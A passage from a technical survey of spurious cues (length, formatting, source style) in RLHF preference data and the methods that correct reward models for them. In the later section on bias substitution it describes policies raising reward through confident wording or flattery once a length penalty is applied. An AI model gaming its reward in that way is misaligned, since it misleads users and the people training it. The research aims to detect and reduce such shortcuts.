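Developers rarely know each user's goal, so the task is harder in practice than in this experiment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker ones. For example, a second dataset in which B is the stronger source would supply the missing cells.

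### Which cues count as artefacts

A source's habits can themselves be useful, so quality and source are not always separate features. A longer answer may contain more information, and a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow. Before removing a cue from the data, a developer needs a way to decide whether it is an artefact.

Gardner and colleagues give the strictest answer. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single simple feature should help predict the label, so every such correlation is spurious. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. In their example, the word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence.

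They also model how people introduce such correlations. Suppose someone collecting data discards, with probability $r$, any example that has the feature and the less expected label. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the expected label has probability $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ that is 67%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%. The Olmo 3 filter for mentions of model identity resembles the extreme case of $r = 1$, because it applied only to chosen responses.

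Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that these correlations differ in kind. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious in the causal sense, because changing that word does not change the label.

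Eisenstein also shows that a feature can matter without being correlated with the label. If writers negate exactly half of their adjectives in both positive and negative reviews, neither the adjective nor the negation on its own predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. Language rarely meets such exact conditions, so nearly every word in any real dataset will be correlated with the label. He concludes that nobody can define a spurious feature without knowledge of the task.

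In preference data, the test that Gardner and colleagues propose would flag almost everything, because two models use most common words at different rates. Even responses from a single model fail the test if it uses more bullets when it is right. A dataset can also pass when preferences depend heavily on a feature, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did for headings in maths and coding. The effects of length would cancel if half of the prompts asked for a brief answer and half for a thorough one, and annotators chose accordingly. Gardner and colleagues would accept such a dataset, since the preferred response depends on the prompt and length together, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that length was irrelevant.

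The strict test is therefore useful for finding cues worth examining, and it suits benchmarks meant to require careful reading. Eisenstein's criterion is better for deciding what to remove from training data, but it is hard to apply to length because the result depends on whether the extra words explain something or are just padding.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish how likely removing a feature is to change the label (its probability of necessity) from how likely adding it is to produce the label (its probability of sufficiency). A stock opening phrase would score low on both, since adding or deleting it rarely changes which response wins the comparison, so a reward model should ignore it. Numbered steps in a recipe may be necessary without being sufficient. Removing them could make the recipe lose the comparison, but adding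 them won't make a recipe with the wrong ingredients win. The reward model should use this feature together with the rest of the response.

Their experiments on natural language inference show why the difference matters. Removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced the model's performance. Necessary features also make testing harder. RoBERTa-large, a language model, often wrongly concluded that one sentence implied another when the two shared most of their words. It was right on 56.2% of one set of such sentence pairs and 93.6% of another, because the first set also required it to handle grammar that was rare in its training data. A test of length bias can go wrong in the same way if its short, correct answers are also unusual in some other respect.

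All of these criteria take the label as given. If a judge actually likes bullet points, a causal test will classify them as a legitimate reason for the label. Whether they should count as one depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

### Whether the label records a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a stable preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual training process with a reward model.) They draw on decades of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, producing what are called non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. Other answers are measurement artefacts, for example when someone misreads the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably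 have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with questions about values.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These classifications are interpretations, and the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes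 are in PRISM. Some ratings may also have changed because people saw the same reply next to different alternatives.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

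These inconsistencies don't average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section gives them as the gap between the two groups. Removing the less consistent half would move the average by about half that gap. The scale may partly explain the direction of the gap, because an annotator who gives every prompt 100 points is perfectly consistent.

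Both datasets contain ratings of single items, and someone whose ratings drift may still rank two responses in the same order each time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such annotators would improve a reward model. The effect on source cues depends on what annotators do when they have no view. Choosing at random adds noise that favours neither source, but if they choose the response that looks more polished, the labels will follow the stronger source's style in the pairs where quality gives little guidance. Showing annotators the same pair again in a different format would help to distinguish these cases.

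Annotators' beliefs about the source may also influence their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences. If annotators guess that a strong model wrote a response and judge it more generously as a result, the source affects the label separately from the quality of the text.

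### Model judges and model-written text

Many developers use language models as judges, and these models have consistent preferences that people may not share. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between products or scientific papers using two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The models usually picked the item with the model-written description. Research assistants, who didn't know which was which, preferred GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time. But they preferred its paper abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may simply have picked the better writing in that case. The human sample was small, and the assistants chose between descriptions while the models recommended a product or paper.

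*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalyses the larger version of the study that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 21,828 choices by five language models, each of which had also written descriptions. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on its business. The data are public, and the figures rebuilt from them match the published ones.

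The reanalysis also tested whether each model favoured its own writing more than the other models did. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would have detected a 5-point advantage 97% of the time, so any preference for their own text was much smaller than the preference they shared. These five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin cites other studies in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

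Developers may replace a judge from the same family as one of their sources, or keep only the labels on which several judges agree. These common safeguards are less reliable if all the judges like the same style, because their agreement is then weak evidence of what people would choose. The risk is clearest when one response in a pair is human-written. It may extend to pairs of models, since the same five judges chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions only 55–76% of the time, while people chose them 29% of the time. The judges' rates rose more steeply than people's between the two models, though nobody in this study compared the two models' texts directly.

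A liking for such prose is a genuine preference if the reward model is meant to predict GPT-4's choices, but an artefact of using a model in place of shoppers if it is meant to predict what shoppers want. Human labels on the same pairs can show the difference, which the model's labels alone can't. If people choose the judges' favourite only 36% of the time, about 98 independent pairs are enough to distinguish that from an even split, with the same significance and power as before.

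## Changes to data and training that reduce the problem

Developers can weaken an unwanted cue by collecting different comparison pairs, adding artificial ones or changing the loss. These methods work best on a cue that someone can name and measure, such as length, and less well on the identity of a source, which shows in many small habits.

### Collecting different pairs

A developer whose responses come from two models can keep equal numbers of wins for each. If model A wins 70% of its pairs against model B, roughly as Gemma did against Mistral, keeping all of B's wins and three sevenths of A's leaves 60% of the pairs, and the source alone no longer predicts the label. But discarding those wins also multiplies the odds of an A win by 3/7 for every kind of pair. The best-fitting scores therefore fall by log(7/3), about 0.85 points, for any response that looks like A's. This cancels the judge's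 bias if its liking for A's style had added 0.85 points, but if A won because its answers were better, the reward model learns to penalise A's style.

Selecting pairs by their content instead of their label avoids this deduction. In the bullet example, only the strong model is right in 31.5% of pairs, and only the weak model is right in 16.5%. Keeping equal numbers of each kind discards about 31% of the pairs that contain exactly one right answer. Bullets then appear in 55% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so they no longer help predict which answer is right. The method needs answers that someone can check, and it leaves few pairs if the weak model is rarely the only one that is right. If the labels always favour A, there are no pairs with the opposite label to balance against, so someone has to judge the responses first.

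Drawing both responses from the same model removes the source cue completely, but fewer of the pairs are informative. A model that is right 95% of the time produces one right and one wrong answer in only 9.5% of its pairs. Pairing it with a model that is right 55% of the time raises that share to 45.5%, so same-source collection needs nearly five times as many pairs to get the same number with one right and one wrong answer. The reward model also is not trained on the mistakes that other models make. And if the model that writes the responses uses bullets more often when it is right, bullets still predict the label.

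Keeping only pairs of similar length addresses little besides the length cue. In EmoPrefer, it would discard about four fifths of the pairs and leave the generator cue almost intact. Matched pairs also contain no information about how to score length, so the reward model may keep whatever length preference its base model had. Training on pairs of unequal length in which the longer response wins half the time would correct that preference. But if longer answers really were better, it would also penalise length, just as balancing the winners can penalise A.

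When the chosen response is a small revision of the rejected one, the two differ little, but only the chosen one shows the reviser's habits. A developer could have the reviser write both versions, one that fixes a fault and one that rewords the text but keeps the fault. This takes two extra generations per pair and covers only the faults the reviser notices.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

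The method in *RRM* (2024) needs no new responses or judgements. It starts from a causal graph in which the prompt and both responses determine a "contextual signal", meaning how well each response meets the request. The responses alone determine an artefact, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The method aims to make the reward model's predicted label depend only on the contextual signal.

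For each preference pair, the method draws two more pairs at random from the dataset. The prompt now has six candidate responses, two of its own and four borrowed from other prompts, which form 14 new pairs. In eight of them, one of the prompt's own responses beats a borrowed one, even if it lost its original comparison. In the other six, both responses are borrowed and the label is a tie, with a target probability of 0.5. Half of the borrowed responses were chosen in their original pairs and half were rejected, so bullet points are as common among the losers as among the winners in the first eight pairs.

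The paper's claim that a reward model trained on this data has no causal link from artefact to label is too strong. None of the added pairs contains two responses that both fit the prompt, and the loss on the original pairs hasn't changed. A network could therefore satisfy all 14 added pairs by rewarding bullets only in responses that fit the prompt. The method relies on networks learning a simpler rule that scores bullets the same way in every response. The planted-phrase experiment suggests that they do so at least partly, since the reward model trained this way was less biased towards the planted words.

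The added pairs don't remove cues that depend on the prompt. If the strong model often restates the question before answering, the restatement fits only its own prompt, so it is part of the contextual signal in the graph. The added pairs may even strengthen this cue, because repeating the prompt's words helps identify the response that belongs to it. A preference for headings in maths and against them in coding could persist in the same way.

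The added pairs cause the opposite problem for qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as safety. They can label a safe and an unsafe borrowed response as a tie, or rank an unsafe response above a borrowed one because the unsafe one is on topic. The paper acknowledges this and suggests filtering the added pairs with a safety model.

The main test used a reward model built from Gemma-2-9B-IT that reads both responses together. The ordinary version trained on 700,000 pairs from eight sources. The robust version added only pairs that the ordinary model predicted badly, for a total of 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A version with 2 billion parameters gained only 1.2 points. A quirk of the training data probably doesn't explain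 a gain on a separate benchmark, but part of the gain could come from training on more than three times as many examples.

### Ties between two versions of one answer

A tie between two versions of the same answer closes the gap that borrowed responses leave open, because both versions fit the prompt. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *SELECTIVE TIE LEARNING*, build such ties for DPO. They take a chosen response and apply a known edit that changes its spurious features but roughly preserves its content. Either version can then be labelled the winner, with equal probability. If $m$ is the lead that the implicit reward gives to one version, the average loss on the tie is

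$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$.

The bullet example shows roughly how many ties this takes. Suppose a reward model sees only formatting and trains on 100 source-set pairs. In 56 of them only the chosen response has bullets, and in 6 only the rejected one does, so the best-fitting bonus for bullets is log(56/6), or 2.23 points. Adding 100 ties whose versions differ only in bullets reduces it to log(106/56), about 0.64. Adding 1,000 instead would still leave a bonus of about 0.09.

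Because every extra tie adds training time, Moya and colleagues looked for the most useful ones. A tie has no immediate effect if the model already scores both versions equally, and its effect grows with the gap between the scores. Under their simpler rule, they therefore train a model on the original pairs, measure the gap for every candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest gaps, whichever version scores higher. A second rule, which takes more computation, also estimates how the rest of the training data would alter each tie's effect, since correcting the model's reliance on one feature can increase its reliance on another.

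Moya and colleagues prove that each rule is optimal under its own conditions. Both proofs assume a model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and hold only for small changes. The simpler rule also requires the edits to vary in the same directions as the spurious features in the original data. In tests that included language models, the selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

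For neural models, the estimate of reliance is the average squared lead on a separate set of ties that are new to the model. It measures only features that the edits change, so a reward model could score zero and still recognise a source by its vocabulary.

### Separate scores and correlation penalties

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss instead of the data. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). Training fits the labels with the sum of the two scores, while extra terms push everything related to length into the length head. In outline, with $r = r_Q + r_L$, the loss is

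$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a response, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the quality head then scores responses for the language model.

Training a quality head to have no correlation with length assumes that quality is unrelated to length. If true quality had a correlation of 0.5 with length, the head would miss a quarter of the variance in quality. Its scores can also still depend on other traces of the source, such as headings. And because the correlation is computed over a batch of mixed prompts, it can be zero even when the head scores long answers higher on some prompts and short answers higher on others.

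*RRM* trained ODIN on the same data as its own reward models. It used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses by Gemma-2-9B-IT, then trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. MT-Bench scores conversations.

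| Reward model | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, plain | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| With borrowed responses | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| The same, without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Gemma wrote all the responses that the reward models ranked, so none of them could gain by recognising which model had written a response. ODIN, which corrects for length, had a plain win rate four points below the ordinary reward model's but a length-controlled rate 15 points higher. Which result matters depends on whether the judge preferred longer answers out of bias or because they had useful content. The borrowed responses improved both rates, though the plain rate rose by only about two points. Their ties made hardly any difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from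 pairs that teach a reward model to prefer on-topic answers.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the correlation penalty to several cues at once. (They call their method PRISM, but it has no connection with the preference dataset of that name.) They treat changes such as lengthening a response or altering its tone as members of a mathematical group, and look for a reward that stays the same under all of them. Averaging over every possible change is impractical, so they describe each response by a feature embedding $\Phi_j$ for each shortcut $j$. The similarity of the two responses is

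$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(x,y_c) - \Phi_j(x,y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are not negative and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. $K$ is 1 when the responses match on every listed shortcut and close to 0 when they differ greatly. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

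The similarity term increases the lead required when the two responses match, so these pairs influence training more. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, a fully matched pair whose chosen response leads by 2 points pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, instead of the usual 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the listed shortcuts can't explain, and the second term discourages the model from using those shortcuts in general.

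The theory fits text only loosely, because every transformation in a group must be reversible, but shortening an answer can delete facts that no later edit can recover. The method also needs a detector for each shortcut. A developer could use a source classifier as one of these detectors, but the penalty might then remove signs of quality along with style, as may have happened when the EmoPrefer audit adapted ODIN. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on several preference datasets that differ from the training data, and they find that language models trained with the resulting reward model depend less on shortcuts. Those datasets may still share habits common to many strong models.

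### Less weight for pairs that depend on surface features

*DynaCF*, from 2026, keeps the preference pairs and labels as they are but changes how much each pair counts. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each chosen response with different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. During training, the method compares the chosen response's lead over the rejected one before and after each edit. If $m$ is the original lead and $m_k$ the lead after edit $k$, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

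$$s = \operatorname{mean}_k |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot \operatorname{mean}_k \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s).$$

The second part of $s$ is an extra penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. If the edits shrink a lead of 2.0 points to 1.4 on average without reversing it, the pair keeps 40% of its weight.

In the bullet example, an edit that strips the bullets lowers the weight of the 56 pairs in which only the chosen response has them. The six conflict pairs keep full weight because their chosen responses have no bullets to remove. As the bonus for bullets falls, the weights of the 56 pairs rise again, and for a reward model that sees only formatting, the bonus settles at about 0.77 points instead of 2.23. The method needs at least a few conflict pairs, because lowering the weight of pairs that all favour bullets can't teach a reward model the opposite.

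The researchers trained Qwen3-based reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3 and tested them on three other collections. The table gives the overall scores and the scores on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected response has the more attractive length or formatting.

| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, reweighted | 8B, ordinary | 8B, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
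| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The hard pairs are the best evidence, because a reward model can't do well on them by following style. The smaller model only reached chance accuracy on these pairs. On RewardBench 2, the larger model barely improved. The smaller one gained 6.1 points on the safety questions, but apologetic words strongly predict the chosen response in that subset, so a stronger preference for apologies could explain part of the gain.

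Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's RM-Bench score to 66.4, below the score from ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet developed the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to expose. The method also edits only chosen responses, and it assumes that rules can change their style without changing their meaning.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

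Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a method that removes one bias can make another worse. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning then produces different ones. If the correction removes the reward for length, the language model can raise its score through another feature that the reward model rewards, such as sounding confident.

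This can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in the reference model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation $\rho$. Suppose also that the reward model adds one point per unit of each. At β = 1, reinforcement learning raises average confidence by $1 + \rho$, or by 1 if the reward for length is removed. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, removing the length reward therefore doubles the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1, while with a correlation of +0.5 it reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1.

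The reward model and test responses are the same in both cases, so no score on those responses can tell the two cases apart. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version by constructing four reference models. The same correction succeeds for the first, succeeds with a side effect for the second, shifts the bias elsewhere for the third and only makes the responses worse for the fourth. All four cases look identical on the fixed test set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every response. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

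In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. When the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed at about 61–62%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The average confidence that the model stated in its answers rose from 80% to 84%.

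The penalty clearly lowered accuracy, since accuracy stayed at its original level in training without it. The evidence that the training pressure shifted to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't measure whether confident wording earned higher rewards in the new responses. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers in some other way. The size of the damage is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the lower accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

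A second experiment applied two published length corrections to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, then used the corrected models to pick the best of several responses. Zeyu Huang and colleagues' calibration (2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues' correction finds the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. The table gives the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's picks against the uncorrected model's.

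| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
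| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts grew in size for three of the five reward models, and for two of those it also changed from positive to negative. On school maths, calibration made the Allen Institute's reward model favour longer answers and lowered the accuracy of its picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better and improved four of the five reward models, although three of the paper's authors had helped develop that method. A correction can therefore fail outside the test used to check it. The researchers didn't measure whether another bias had grown.

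A length correction can also fail by removing something useful. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time because it explains more, a reward model that ignores length drops from 70% to 50% accuracy on those pairs. Neither experiment compared corrected scores with human choices on such pairs, so the size of this loss in practice is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several correction strengths. If a weaker correction improves the language model's responses, the full one was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction probably removes information about quality.

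They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without side effects, and 12 measured an improvement in the trained language model without tracking all the other features that might have changed. They recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two unrelated language models and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Measuring sycophancy matters because it can vary with length. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could reward flattery.

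When the source sets the label, every trace of the strong source predicts it, so a reward model can easily substitute one trace for another even before reinforcement learning starts. In the earlier example, 100 weak features together identified the chosen response about 92% of the time. With half of them neutralised, the rest still identify it about 84% of the time. A developer can check for this by sampling several correct answers per prompt from a third model and selecting the one the reward model scores highest, before and after the correction. If a source classifier scores the selected answers as just as similar to the strong model's writing as before, the correction has removed a feature but the reward model still prefers the source.
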